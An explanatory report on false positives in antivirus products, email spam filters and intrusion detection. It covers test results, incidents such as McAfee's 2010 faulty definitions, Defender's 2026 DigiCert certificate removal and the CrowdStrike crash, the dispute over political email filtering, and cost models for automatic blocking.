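Under AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Methodology*, testers always choose "Allow" when a product asks the user for a decision. If this infects the computer, they record the case as "user-dependent" and give the product half a point. The laboratory recorded no user-dependent cases in nearly 390,000 trials with default settings across its September 2025 and March 2026 tests, which exposed 19 and 20 products, respectively, to about 10,000 malicious files each.

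One reason to stop asking users is that they have little basis for an answer. Someone who wants to run the photo program may not recognize the name of the trojan in the warning. AV-Comparatives also warns that people who see many false alarms begin to ignore all alarms. Asking users provides no protection if they click "Allow" out of habit.

### Protection rates and false alarms

The two most recent rounds of AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2025 and 2026) used current consumer products on fully updated Windows 11 computers.

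| | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 19 | 20 |
| Malicious files | 9,995 | 10,000 |
| Protection rate, lowest to highest | 99.48% to 100% | 99.09% to 99.98% |
| Average protection rate | 99.92% | 99.79% |
| False alarms, fewest to most | 3 to 85 | 2 to 54 |
| Average number of false alarms | 23 | 14 |
| Microsoft Defender | 100%, 27 false alarms | 99.93%, 3 false alarms |

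The products differ much more in their false alarms than in their protection. In March 2026 the best and worst protection rates were less than one percentage point apart, while Panda made 27 times as many false alarms as Kaspersky. A vendor can reach a high protection rate by blocking every unfamiliar program, so AV-Comparatives lowers a product's award for making more than ten false alarms. In 2025 McAfee and Microsoft both blocked every malicious file, but because of their false alarms Microsoft received the second-lowest of four award levels and McAfee the lowest.

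The testers select recent and common malicious files, using data on what is infecting users. They group similar variants so that one family does not dominate the set. In *Sample quality for the Malware Protection Test*, an older note, AV-Comparatives said to expect high rates with such a selection. Since 2026 the laboratory has also cut the set to 10,000 files by discarding the oldest ones that every product detected. That makes the test harder, so the lower average in 2026 is not evidence that protection got worse.

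Neither set represents malware written for a single victim. AV-Comparatives tests that separately, and its *Advanced Threat Protection Test 2025* (2025) used only 15 attacks. A rate of 99.9% against common malware is therefore weak evidence of how a product would perform against an attacker who writes new malware and tries it against the product beforehand.

The false-alarm counts are harder to interpret because the reports do not state how many clean files the laboratory used, which makes it impossible to calculate a false-positive rate. The counts also change quickly. Between the two tests, Defender's count fell from 27 to 3 and McAfee's from 46 to 14, while K7's rose from 8 to 24. The laboratory constantly updates its clean files, so a lower count may mean that the product improved or just that the new set has fewer files it mistakes for malware.

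According to AV-Comparatives, its clean files as of 2018 came from ordinary users' computers, partly through repair shops, and from magazine DVDs and download sites. More than a third of the program files had a valid digital signature. The files in the set tended to be newer and somewhat more common than those on users' computers.

AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) counts several alarms about one application as one and excludes alarms about tools for cracking software licenses. Most of the files that cause false alarms have few users, often fewer than a hundred. The results rarely include files with hundreds of thousands of users or more, because vendors have usually put such files on an allow-list or correct the mistake very quickly. So a test on a particular day will probably miss the rare mistakes that do the most damage.

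Different products also make the same mistakes. In March 2026, 15 of the 20 products flagged parts of a harmless package called Thinkgrinder. Several of them license the same detection engine, and AV-Comparatives complains that vendors increasingly treat a file as malware because competitors do. So agreement between several products is weaker evidence that a file is malicious than it seems.

### A test with 7.7 million clean files

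AV-TEST's study is ten years old, but it includes the number of clean files tested. From January 2015 to February 2016, the institute tested 19 consumer and 14 business products on 7.7 million clean files, including new files from Windows and Office. AhnLab's product had the most false alarms of the consumer products, flagging 98 clean files, or about one in 79,000 (0.0013%). The highest count among the business products was 49.

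If an antivirus program had AhnLab's false-alarm rate and detected nearly all malware, about 89% of its alarms would be correct on a computer where one file in 10,000 was malicious. If only one file in a million was malicious, the figure would fall to about 7%, although there would be few alarms.

Judging what programs do seems harder than judging files. AV-TEST also installed and used 280 legitimate applications with each product. Of the 19 consumer products, seven blocked nothing by mistake, eleven wrongly blocked actions by one to six applications, and Comodo did so for 29, or about 10%. These rates are not directly comparable with those from the file scan, since one application can contain hundreds of files. Some products wrongly flagged popular programs such as Notepad++ and WinRAR.

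### McAfee removes a part of Windows

On April 21, 2010, McAfee released a set of virus definitions numbered 5958. A new signature for a virus McAfee called W32/Wecorl.a also matched svchost.exe, a genuine Windows file, on computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3. Windows uses svchost.exe to run many of its background services, including networking. When McAfee's software removed the file, computers lost their network connection and restarted repeatedly.

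McAfee withdrew the definitions within hours and published corrected ones. This protected computers that had not yet received the faulty version, but the affected ones could not download anything. Technicians had to go to each affected computer, start it in a restricted mode and restore svchost.exe from quarantine or copy it from an unaffected machine. In large organizations this could take days.

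McAfee estimated that the fault had affected less than half a percent of its business customers. Those affected included the University of Michigan's medical school, where about 8,000 of 25,000 computers crashed. Some hospitals in Rhode Island postponed surgery and stopped treating emergency patients without traumatic injuries. Kentucky's state police shut down the computers in their patrol cars, and the Australian supermarket chain Coles closed some stores.

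McAfee told customers that a recent change to its testing had let the faulty definitions through. Its test computers had not included Windows XP Service Pack 3 together with the current version of its business software, a combination many customers used. McAfee promised extra checks on any signature that could affect critical system files. It also said it would add an online allow-list of such files, so that a bad signature alone could no longer remove one.

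### Defender removes two trusted certificates

In April 2026 an attacker gained control of a support analyst's computer at DigiCert, a company that issues digital certificates. Software developers use some of these certificates to sign their programs so that Windows can verify who made them. The attacker obtained genuine signing certificates and used some to make malware look trustworthy. DigiCert revoked 60 certificates, 27 because it linked them to the attacker and the rest as a precaution, according to an incident report quoted in Neowin's *Microsoft Defender flagging "Cerdigent" trojan malware on Windows 11, Server PCs worldwide*.

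Microsoft quickly wrote a detection for the misused certificates and called it Trojan:Win32/Cerdigent.A!dha. As Underhill (2026) explains in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*, the rule was too broad and also matched two of DigiCert's root certificates, which Windows uses to verify the other certificates that DigiCert issues. On some computers, Defender quarantined the entries for these roots in the registry, the database where Windows stores its settings, and Windows stopped trusting the roots.

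A missing root certificate can affect many programs. Azerbaijan's government computer emergency team warned in *Microsoft Defender mistakenly flags DigiCert Root Certificates as malware* (2026) that browsers might reject legitimate websites and that Windows might fail to verify legitimate software. Underhill reports that some organizations took the alerts for real infections and rebuilt whole systems. The number of computers that lost the certificates is not public, but Notebookcheck, a technology website, describes the two roots as present on virtually every Windows computer.

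The faulty update dates from April 30, but the questions on Microsoft's forum began on May 3. In one of the first, *Trojan:Win32/Cerdigent.A!dha*, posted at 11:33 UTC, Sandlund (2026) asked whether the alert was a false positive. Less than four hours later, a volunteer moderator replied that a new set of definitions, version 1.449.430.0, had solved the problem. The reason for the three-day gap is unclear. Administrators may have been slow to connect the symptoms, or a later change may have triggered most of the alerts.

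Another forum thread shows how confusing the alerts were. Hussain (2026), in *'Cerdigent' high-severity malware was detected*, posted logs of Defender deleting the certificates and asked for an explanation. Within 20 seconds, the forum's AI assistant answered that the behavior was "expected" and that Defender had removed a trojan. About 45 minutes after the question, a user checked the identifier of one deleted certificate against the list on DigiCert's website and found that the certificate was genuine. A Microsoft moderator confirmed the false positive the next day.

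This mistake was much easier to reverse than McAfee's because the corrected definitions also restored the certificates automatically, and the affected computers could still start and generally download updates. In *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware*, Hanspal (2026), writing for DigiCert, told customers they only needed to update Defender. Administrators who restrict updates had to check for the certificates by hand, and one forum user still saw the alert on May 8 after updating, although this may have been an old entry in the program's history. Microsoft said it had corrected the alert logic, but does not seem to have announced any change to how it tests or releases detections.

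### CrowdStrike's faulty update

On July 19, 2024, the American company CrowdStrike sent a new configuration file to Falcon, its security software for businesses. Falcon crashed while reading the file, which caused about 8.5 million Windows computers to crash, by Microsoft's estimate. This was the most damaging failure of a security product in recent years, but it was not a false positive, because Falcon had not mistaken a harmless file for malware.

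The file contained rules for recognizing attacks that misuse named pipes, a channel through which Windows programs exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the rules could refer to 21 pieces of information about each event, but Falcon supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value for the 21st, so Falcon had never tried to read it. One of the new rules required a particular value, so Falcon tried to read the 21st and read memory outside the list of 20. Part of Falcon runs inside the Windows kernel, where such an error crashes the whole computer. The program that checked new rules had missed the problem because it was designed on the assumption that Falcon would supply all 21 values.

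CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. As with McAfee, the correction came too late for most of the affected machines, because Falcon loads early when Windows starts and many computers crashed again before they could download anything. Technicians had to start them in safe mode and delete the file, often after finding the recovery key for an encrypted disk. Ten days later CrowdStrike said that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online. Delta Air Lines alone canceled about 7,000 flights.

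This crash came from the way the software processed its rules, so fewer false positives would not have prevented it. CrowdStrike later made Falcon check that a value exists before reading it, and corrected the program that validates new rules.

Defender had a similar but milder failure in August 2026. After Microsoft released an update to close a security hole, users around the world reported that virus scans crashed and Defender's services stopped, according to WinFuture's *Windows Defender* (2026). The computers reportedly lost some of their protection but, unlike those of CrowdStrike's customers, did not become unusable.

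### Staged release and the cost of waiting

A vendor can limit both kinds of failure by releasing updates in stages. It installs an update on its own computers, then sends it to perhaps 1% of customers and watches for crashes, for machines that stop reporting and for a sudden rise in one detection. If nothing looks wrong, it sends the update to everyone else. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to only 1% of the computers that crashed and then stopped, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

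CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But the configuration files that defined what Falcon looked for went to everyone at once, including customers who had chosen to wait. The company treated these files as data that needed to arrive quickly. After the crash, it began to stage them too and gave customers more control over when they receive them.

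Releasing a signature quickly matters because it is most useful while the malware is still spreading. Microsoft's detection for the DigiCert certificates responded to malware that attackers were already using. Staging the release also gives attackers some warning, because they can install the antivirus product themselves. If their copy is among the first to receive a new signature, they can change their malware before most customers have it. Vendors can reduce this problem by keeping some detection rules on their own servers, where, as AV-Comparatives notes, malware authors cannot adapt to them so quickly.

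A simple calculation shows what has to be weighed. Let *p* be the chance that an update disables the computers that receive it, and *c* the cost of repairing one. Let *r* be the chance per hour that a computer without the update catches the new malware, *h* the cost of that infection, and *D* the average delay in hours that staging adds. If the first stage is small and always reveals a fault, staging is worthwhile when

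*pc* > *rDh*.

Suppose that one update in 10,000 is disastrous, that staging adds two hours, and that a disabled computer costs as much to repair as an infected one. Staging is then worthwhile if fewer than one unprotected computer in 20,000 catches the malware each hour. An ordinary trojan probably spreads more slowly than that, but a fast worm, which copies itself from machine to machine, could far exceed that rate. Assuming equal costs understates the case for staging, because a bad update that disables a hospital's computers all at once does more harm than the same number of separate failures.

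Staging also works only if the fault shows up during the first stage. A computer that keeps restarting is hard to overlook, but a missing root certificate may cause no trouble until someone opens a website or program that depends on it. If Defender was already removing the certificates on April 30, a first stage lasting a few hours might well have ended before anyone complained.

Some checks take little time. Before release, a vendor can run each new signature on healthy computers with common versions of Windows and reject it if it flags any part of the system. McAfee's signature would have failed this test on Windows XP Service Pack 3. Antivirus software can also require a person's confirmation before it removes a critical system component, even if a signature matches it. The list of protected components has to include registry entries as well as files, since the certificates that Defender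 removed were stored in the registry.

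## Email filtering and the messages it wrongly diverts

A mail filter's mistakes are harder to notice than those of antivirus software, because the computer still starts and the intended recipient may never learn that anyone sent the message. Whether anyone corrects the mistake depends largely on where the filter put the message.

### One message on its way to the inbox

Suppose a small supplier emails a customer an invoice as a Word attachment. Mail systems differ in the order of their checks, but most start checking before they receive any of the message's text. When the supplier's server connects, the customer's server looks up the connecting IP address in blocklists, which are shared lists of addresses and domains known for sending spam. Blocklist operators find many spammers with spam traps, email addresses that belong to nobody. Nobody can have signed up for a newsletter from such an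 address, so bulk mail that reaches it comes from a sender who bought, guessed or never checked the address. The customer's server also keeps its own record of each sender's reputation, including how often recipients have complained. If the supplier shares a rented mail server with a spammer, it can inherit the spammer's bad reputation.

Three further checks test whether the message comes from the domain it names. Under SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks the connecting address against that list. Under DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server adds a digital signature, which the receiver verifies with a key that the domain's owner has published. DMARC requires SPF or DKIM to succeed for a domain that matches the sender address the recipient sees, and it lets the domain's owner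 ask receivers to quarantine or reject messages that fail. Legitimate messages sometimes fail these checks because forwarding can break SPF if the forwarding server is not on the list, and a mailing list that adds a footer can break the DKIM signature.

According to *The 2026 Guide to Email Deliverability for Nonprofit Fundraising*, by the consultancy Media Cause, Google and Yahoo began requiring all three checks from bulk senders in 2024. Microsoft and others have since followed, and senders who do not comply now risk having their email rejected outright instead of sent to the junk folder.

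Passing the checks is weak evidence that a sender is honest. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026), a test by the security company Virus Bulletin, describes a fake purchase order that passed all three. The attacker had probably taken over a real company's Microsoft 365 account. Another attacker sent a fake warning about a Danish web domain through Jira, Atlassian's service for tracking support requests, so the message carried a valid Atlassian signature.

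The filter then classifies the text and examines links and attachments. It can compare a link with lists of known phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, or open the page itself. It can open an attachment in a sandbox, an isolated computer where malware can do no damage. The results feed into a score or a set of rules that determines what happens to the message.

| Action | Who may notice a mistake | Who can reverse it |
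|---|---|---|
| Reject during the connection | The sender, who normally gets an error notice | The sender, by fixing the fault or telephoning; the recipient's administrator, by changing a rule |
| Quarantine | The administrator, and the recipient if the system sends a notice | The administrator, sometimes the recipient |
| Junk folder | The recipient, but only by looking there | The recipient |
| Deliver, then remove | A recipient who had already seen the message, or the administrator | The administrator |

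Senders normally learn that something went wrong only when the filter rejects their message. If the supplier's invoice goes to the junk folder, the supplier's server records a successful delivery, and weeks may pass before either company asks about the payment.

Email filters remove some messages after delivery because evidence can arrive late. An attacker can link to a harmless page and replace it once the message is in the inbox, or another recipient may report the same message an hour later. Microsoft (2026), comparing its own email security with competitors' products, calls removal after delivery "an increasingly critical backstop". Like antivirus quarantine, removing a message cannot recover a password that the attacker already has.

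### A filter that counts words

Paul Graham's *A Plan for Spam* (2002) popularized Bayesian filtering, a simple way to classify text that learns from messages a user has already sorted. Graham did not claim to have invented the method. In *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003), he credited two papers from a 1998 conference, and he later told an interviewer, Haskins, that his contribution was a variant that worked well and was easy to implement.

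Suppose a user has sorted 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, and the filter counts how many of each contain three particular words.

| Word | Spam messages | Legitimate messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| urgent | 200 | 20 | 10 |
| invoice | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Thursday | 10 | 100 | 0.1 |

To classify a new message, the filter starts with the odds that any message is spam and multiplies them by the ratio for each word it finds:

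odds of spam = prior odds × ratio for word 1 × ratio for word 2 × …

If half of the user's mail is spam, the prior odds are 1 to 1. A message containing "urgent" and "invoice" then has odds of 1 × 10 × 2 = 20 to 1, which is a probability of 20/21, or 95%. With a threshold of 90%, the filter sends it to the junk folder. If the supplier also writes "as we agreed on Thursday", the odds fall to 20 × 0.1 = 2 to 1, a probability of 67%, and the filter delivers the message.

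The base rate matters here as it does for a virus scanner. If one in ten of the user's messages is spam, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and the message with "urgent" and "invoice" has only a 69% probability of being spam. A filter would therefore send the same message to the junk folder of a user who gets a lot of spam and to the inbox of one who gets little.

The method is "naive" because it multiplies the ratios as if the words occurred independently. In real mail, "wire" and "transfer" tend to appear together, so the filter counts nearly the same evidence twice and produces a probability too close to 0 or 1.

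In Graham's tests the filter missed only 5 spam messages in 1,000 and diverted no legitimate mail (Willison, 2002, *A plan for spam*). These were the inventor's own tests, on spam written before spammers had reason to evade such a filter. Graham expected the method to last because spammers could get past any other barrier but still had to deliver their message. Attackers have since found ways to leave most of the message out of the email. The fake purchase order that Răileanu and Luca describe was a short, ordinary business email. Its attachment contained no malicious code, only a link to a page on GitHub, a respectable site where programmers share code. A filter that counted the words in the email would have had almost no evidence that it was malicious.

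Large providers therefore combine many kinds of evidence. In a letter to a US regulator, Google's lawyers listed the sending address, the domain, whether a bulk sender passes authentication, and what users do with messages (Google 2022). When a user moves a message to the spam folder, Gmail generally sends later mail from that sender there too. If the user adds the sender to their contacts, later messages generally go to the inbox unless they contain malware. Google and Microsoft both also use machine-learning models, which Microsoft combines with rules about particular kinds of links.

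### How often filters err

Google said in the same letter that Gmail blocked nearly 10 million spam messages a minute, which is about 14 billion a day, or nine to ten for each of its 1.5 billion users. It also said that its filters stopped more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. These figures are four years old, and Google did not explain how it counted the spam it missed or give a false-positive rate.

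Virus Bulletin's tests are better evidence because they measure both kinds of error on the same mail. For the June 2026 review, Răileanu and Luca sent 99,011 emails to each product over 16 days in May. Of these, 97,781 were spam from three organizations that collect it, 1,177 were legitimate messages and 53 were newsletters. The products received every message in real time and could see the original sender's IP address. Nine of the eleven products in the published results caught at least 99.3% of the spam without blocking any of the legitimate messages.

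| Product | Spam caught | Phishing caught | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoSpamProxy (highest catch rate) | 99.988% | 99.99% | 0 of 1,177 |
| Zoho Mail (lowest of the nine) | 99.385% | 99.52% | 0 of 1,177 |
| Rspamd Premium | 92.960% | 94.14% | 2 of 1,177 |
| Rspamd (open source) | 68.013% | 54.81% | 39 of 1,177 |

Zoho Mail also blocked two of the 53 newsletters. Eight of the eleven products delivered 98% of the legitimate mail within 30 seconds, and the other three within two minutes.

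A filter can score zero false positives in this test and still block some legitimate mail in normal use. If it wrongly blocked one legitimate message in 400, it would have about a 5% chance of passing all 1,177 in the test without a mistake. At that rate, someone who receives 50 legitimate messages a day would lose one about every eight days. The test measures the rate of missed spam with much less uncertainty because it contains 83 times as much spam as legitimate mail. That ratio also makes the test useless for estimating precision (the share of blocked messages that are spam) in normal use, where only about half of all email is spam.

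The products with published results may also be better than average, because half of the products in the test took part privately and their makers could withhold the results. The published results don't cover Gmail or Microsoft's mail service.

A filter's results can also change within months. In Virus Bulletin's December 2025 *VBSpam email security comparative review*, Coro's product caught 99.758% of spam and wrongly blocked 0.38% of legitimate messages. Its catch rate fell to 92.759% in the March 2026 review, then recovered to 99.925% in June, with no false positives. By contrast, Bitdefender's product caught more than 99.97% of spam with no false positives in all four reviews from September 2025 to June 2026.

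To rank the products, the testers subtract five times the false-positive rate, in which newsletters count for less, from the catch rate. One percentage point of blocked legitimate mail therefore lowers a product's score as much as five points of missed spam. Răileanu and Luca acknowledge that customers have different preferences. A sales office that relies on inquiries from strangers might want a higher penalty for false positives, and a bank worried about phishing might want a lower one.

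### Bulk quarantines at Microsoft

An average rate can also hide mistakes that occur all at once. On February 5, 2026, Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service for organizations, began quarantining legitimate messages as phishing. Microsoft's *EX1227432* (2026), a notice to customers, attributes the problem to an updated rule about web links, meant to catch more sophisticated spam and phishing. A logic error made the rule match thousands of harmless links, and the rule also blocked some messages in Teams, Microsoft's chat service. The incident lasted about seven and a half days, until 14:00 UTC on February 12.

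Much of that time went into recovery. On February 11, IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* reported that Microsoft had released some of the trapped messages but not all. Microsoft eventually said it had released the rest, but a message released a week late can be worthless if it contains a bid with a deadline or a change to an appointment. The notice refers only to "some users" and gives no count of the messages the rule caught.

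IBTimes UK also lists a May 2025 incident in which one of Microsoft's machine-learning models marked Gmail messages as spam. Both a rule and a trained model have therefore caused this kind of failure. In each case, a single change affected many organizations that had no say in it. These failures resemble the faulty antivirus updates from McAfee and Microsoft, except that nobody had to repair a computer by hand.

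### The dispute over political mail

Filtering harms some senders far more than others. The best-known evidence is *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022), a North Carolina State University study of email during the 2020 US election. The researchers opened 102 new email accounts, 34 each on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. They signed them up for mail from the two main presidential candidates, 78 Senate candidates and 156 House candidates, and collected 318,108 messages between July and November.

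The researchers left 22 accounts on each service untouched to see what the filters did without guidance from a user. In these accounts, Gmail sent 67.6% of Republican messages to spam, but only 8.2% of Democratic ones. Outlook sent most messages from both parties to spam, but more of the Democratic ones (95.8%) than the Republican ones (75.4%). Yahoo's spam rate was 14.2 percentage points higher for Democratic messages than for Republican ones.

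The researchers used propensity score matching to test whether the gap arose because Republican and Democratic campaigns write different kinds of email. A statistical model estimated how likely each message was to come from one party, based on features such as length, links, images and capital letters. The researchers then compared only pairs of Republican and Democratic messages with nearly equal scores. They repeated the procedure with words typical of particular topics, such as fundraising or policy issues. Gmail's gap narrowed for some topics but stayed above 40 percentage points throughout.

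Iqbal and colleagues conclude that the sender's party appears to play some role in filtering. This goes further than their matching allows, because the paired emails had similar text but different senders, and a filter that relies on reputation treats identical text differently depending on who sent it. The researchers left out the senders' IP addresses because most campaigns used a few large marketing companies, whose servers a filter was unlikely to block. But a campaign's own domain also has a reputation, which depends partly on how many other recipients have marked its mail as spam, and the researchers could not see those complaints. They say they have "no reason to believe" the email providers meant to influence anyone, and that the filters may have learned from voters' choices.

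Gmail responded strongly when users moved messages out of spam. In four accounts, the researchers moved every message in the spam folder to the inbox every five days. After five rounds, Gmail sent 5.34% of Republican messages and no Democratic ones to spam. Outlook and Yahoo hardly changed. Merely reading the messages made little difference on any service. Gmail users could therefore correct the filter, but only if they looked in the spam folder, which Iqbal and colleagues say users do very infrequently.

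In April 2022 the Republican National Committee (RNC) and the party's two congressional campaign committees cited the study in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission, which enforces US campaign finance law. They argued that Gmail's filter was an illegal corporate contribution to Democrats. Google replied that it applies the same policies to every bulk sender, including its own subsidiary YouTube. It also objected that the study had ignored senders' domains, authentication and other settings, and that 34 accounts could not represent 1.5 billion users.

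The objection about senders is the stronger of the two. The untouched accounts on each service gave very similar results, so more accounts of the same kind would probably not have changed the figures much. But untouched accounts could not represent an ordinary account, with years of history and an owner who sorts the mail.

The Federal Election Commission dismissed the complaint in January 2023. It found in *MUR 7991* (2023) that a contribution must be meant to influence an election, and that Google ran the filter for commercial reasons. It reached this conclusion "even presuming" that the study was sound, so it never ruled on whether the filter treated the parties fairly. It also noted that Google had not specifically explained the difference.

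The RNC's separate lawsuit also failed. A federal appeals court upheld its dismissal in January 2026, ruling that Google is not a "common carrier" like an airline, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's Win in RNC's Spam Email Case Upheld by 9th Cir* (2026). In *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter*, the law professor Eric Goldman thinks the evidence of partisan bias was never credible and that Republican mail may simply have looked more like spam.

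By then a second regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, had become involved. On August 28, 2025, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to the head of Google's parent company. In the letter, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail*, Ferguson (2025) warned that partisan filtering could be an unfair or deceptive practice and might lead to an investigation. He relied on press reports and complaints and presented no new measurements. Google answered that its filters "apply equally" regardless of ideology, as TechRadar's *The FTC thinks Gmail is discriminating with "partisan" spam filters* reported.

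The press reports concerned WinRed, the main Republican fundraising platform. Experts who track spam worldwide told the security journalist Brian Krebs (2025) that WinRed's sending methods were to blame, having become much more like a spammer's than those of its Democratic counterpart, ActBlue. In late July 2025, mail with WinRed links hit spam traps about four times as often as ActBlue's, according to Krebs's figures as cited in the Washington Examiner's *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations*. That opinion article argues that even if the filters worked as intended, a few companies hold great power over political communication and answer to almost nobody for it.

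Barrabi (2026), in *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year*, reports on a later study by the economists Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell, who examined two periods in 2025 when WinRed mail was landing in spam. In the second, from June 30 to September 15, first-time donations through WinRed were 75% below normal across Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. That period ended when Google stopped using a popular blocklist. The economists estimated $117 million in lost donations over both periods. This comes to more than $800 for each missing first donation, so it may include later gifts from the same donors. It also depends heavily on what the economists took as normal. The timing is more informative, because three competing services diverted the same sender's mail at once. This suggests a common cause, such as a shared blocklist or the way WinRed sent its mail, more than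 the politics of one company.

### Low on average, high for some senders

Whatever the cause, a low average error rate can hide results like these. Suppose a provider handles a million legitimate messages, of which 1,000 come from campaigns that the recipients signed up to hear from. If the filter diverts 0.05% of the ordinary mail and 60% of the campaign mail, it wrongly diverts about 500 ordinary messages and 600 campaign messages. Its overall false-positive rate is 0.11%, but more than half of the mistakes fall on the campaigns, which sent a thousandth of the mail. A test with 1,177 legitimate messages would probably include one or two campaign messages.

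Mistakes are also harder to define in email filtering than in malware detection. Google defines spam as mail the user does not want, according to Iqbal and colleagues. The researchers had signed up for every message in their study, so by that standard each diversion looks like an error. But a voter who once gave ten dollars and now gets six appeals a day may not want them, and two people on the same list can disagree about the same email. A provider that learns from recipients' complaints has to apply some recipients' judgments to others.

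Google has made an exception for political senders. Its Gmail Verified Sender Program started on September 8, 2026, eight weeks before the midterm elections. Horne (2026) explains in *Gmail is making it a little harder for you to ignore political fundraising emails* that participating candidates, parties and other political committees can avoid the usual spam filtering. They must verify their identity, meet security requirements and keep their spam rate below 0.3%. The security requirements matter because an attacker who took over an exempt committee's account could reach its supporters' inboxes more easily.

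## When acting without asking is worth the errors

When few files are infected, most of a virus scanner's alarms can be false. Stefan Axelsson showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that the same problem affects software that watches a network for break-ins.

Suppose one event in 10,000 is hostile, and the software detects 99% of hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Among a million events, it raises 99 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only 9% of its alarms are correct. Perfect detection would add one correct alarm. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would remove about 900 false alarms and raise the correct share to about half.

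Axelsson's example was a network with a couple of dozen users and two attempted break-ins a day among 100,000 events. For two thirds of its alarms to be correct, even software that caught every break-in could wrongly flag only about one event in 100,000. At one in 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day and two real ones. A security officer might have time to check them all, but Axelsson thought the officer would soon stop caring. Studies of industrial control rooms suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm before half of its warnings are false.

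Axelsson assumed these numbers, but a later measurement is even less favorable. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite a field study of one security operations center, the team that monitors an organization's security alerts. In that study, *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* by Yang, Chen and colleagues, only about 0.01% of the daily alerts were linked to a true attack. The precision, meaning the share of alerts that were correct, was therefore about one in 10,000.

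How bad false positives are depends partly on what counts as false. Practitioners interviewed by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic for *99% False Positives* attributed most false positives to "benign triggers", where the alarm is accurate but the behavior has a legitimate explanation. For instance, a detector may correctly report that an employee logged in from abroad at three in the morning, but if the employee is on a business trip, software that responds by locking them out has made a mistake.

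### A rule for acting first and reviewing later

After an alarm, a defender can ask a person to check it before anything happens, or let the software act and correct its mistakes later. Four quantities determine which is cheaper on average:

- *p*, the chance that the alarm is correct;
- *D*, the damage a real attack does while the person is checking;
- *W*, the cost of a wrong block until someone undoes it;
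- *r*, the cost of checking in advance.

Checking first costs *r* every time, plus *D* if the attack is real, for an average of *r* + *pD*. Acting at once costs *W* if the alarm is false, for an average of (1 − *p*)*W*. Acting at once is therefore cheaper when

*pD* + *r* > (1 − *p*)*W*, or *p* > (*W* − *r*) / (*D* + *W*).

Here *r* includes only the work that acting at once saves. If someone reviews every block afterward as carefully as they would have beforehand, *r* is zero and the threshold is *W* / (*D* + *W*). Mail filters save nearly all the work, because nobody examines most diverted messages.

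Blocking can be worthwhile even when the probability of a threat is far below 50%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraud would cost far more than annoying a customer.

A defender can also ignore the alarm. If *L* is the total damage from an unstopped attack, acting is better than ignoring the alarm only when *p* exceeds *W* / (*L* + *W*). *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a similar choice for doctors, who can do nothing, test further or treat without a test.

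Defenders are sometimes right to ignore an alarm even when it is certainly correct. In *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, Lee, Fan and colleagues rated the damage from a simple port scan (a search for open services on a network) at 2 points and the burden of responding at 5, so they would only log it. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) similarly finds that in long campaigns, the ongoing burden of countermeasures can exceed the risk they remove, even with perfect detectors.

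Whether acting without asking is worth the errors also depends on how common attacks are. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, assumed that missing an intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm. For one detector, they found that a defender should ignore every alarm if fewer than about seven sessions in 100 million are intrusions. If more than seven in 1,000 are, the defender should treat every session as an intrusion, even without an alarm.

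### Four worked cases

The dollar amounts below are invented, and a different organization could reasonably choose very different ones.

| Case | *D* | *W* | *r* | Act at once if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering a 35-second flood | $1,000 | $200 | $5 | 16% |
| Diverting one spam message | $0 | $1 | $0.10 | 90% |
| Quarantining one suspect file | $500 | $50 | $5 | 8% |
| Isolating a hospital server | $50,000 | $100,000 | $100 | 67% |

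The flood ends before anyone could finish reviewing it, so *D* is the entire damage and a review would prevent none of it. The choice is therefore between filtering automatically and not filtering at all. If *L* equals *D*, filtering is better when *p* is above 17%.

A suspected spam message can wait in a queue without doing harm. If checking were free, the threshold would be 100%, and a person should read every message the filter was not certain about. But a six-second check at $60 an hour costs ten cents, which lowers the threshold to 90%. If an unwanted message costs its recipient only five cents in wasted time, no one should check at all, and the filter should divert the message if *p* is above 95% and deliver it otherwise. Checking the roughly 14 billion messages that Gmail blocks every day would cost $1.4 billion at ten cents each.

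The threshold for the suspect file is low because restoring an ordinary file costs little, while malware can steal passwords before an analyst gets to it. In the earlier example, where one file in 10,000 is malicious, 89% of the antivirus program's alarms are correct, well above the threshold. If only one file in a million is malicious, 7% of the same program's alarms are correct, just below the threshold. If the file is part of Windows and removing it costs $2,000 in repairs and lost work, the threshold rises to 80%, which supports asking a person before removing system files.

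Isolating the hospital server cuts it off from the network, which could force staff to work on paper and postpone treatment. Software whose alarms are correct 9% of the time falls far short of the 67% threshold. But if the intruder could encrypt most of the hospital's records before the check is finished, making *D* $2 million, the threshold would fall below 5%. The same software would then meet it, although it would isolate ten healthy servers for every compromised one.

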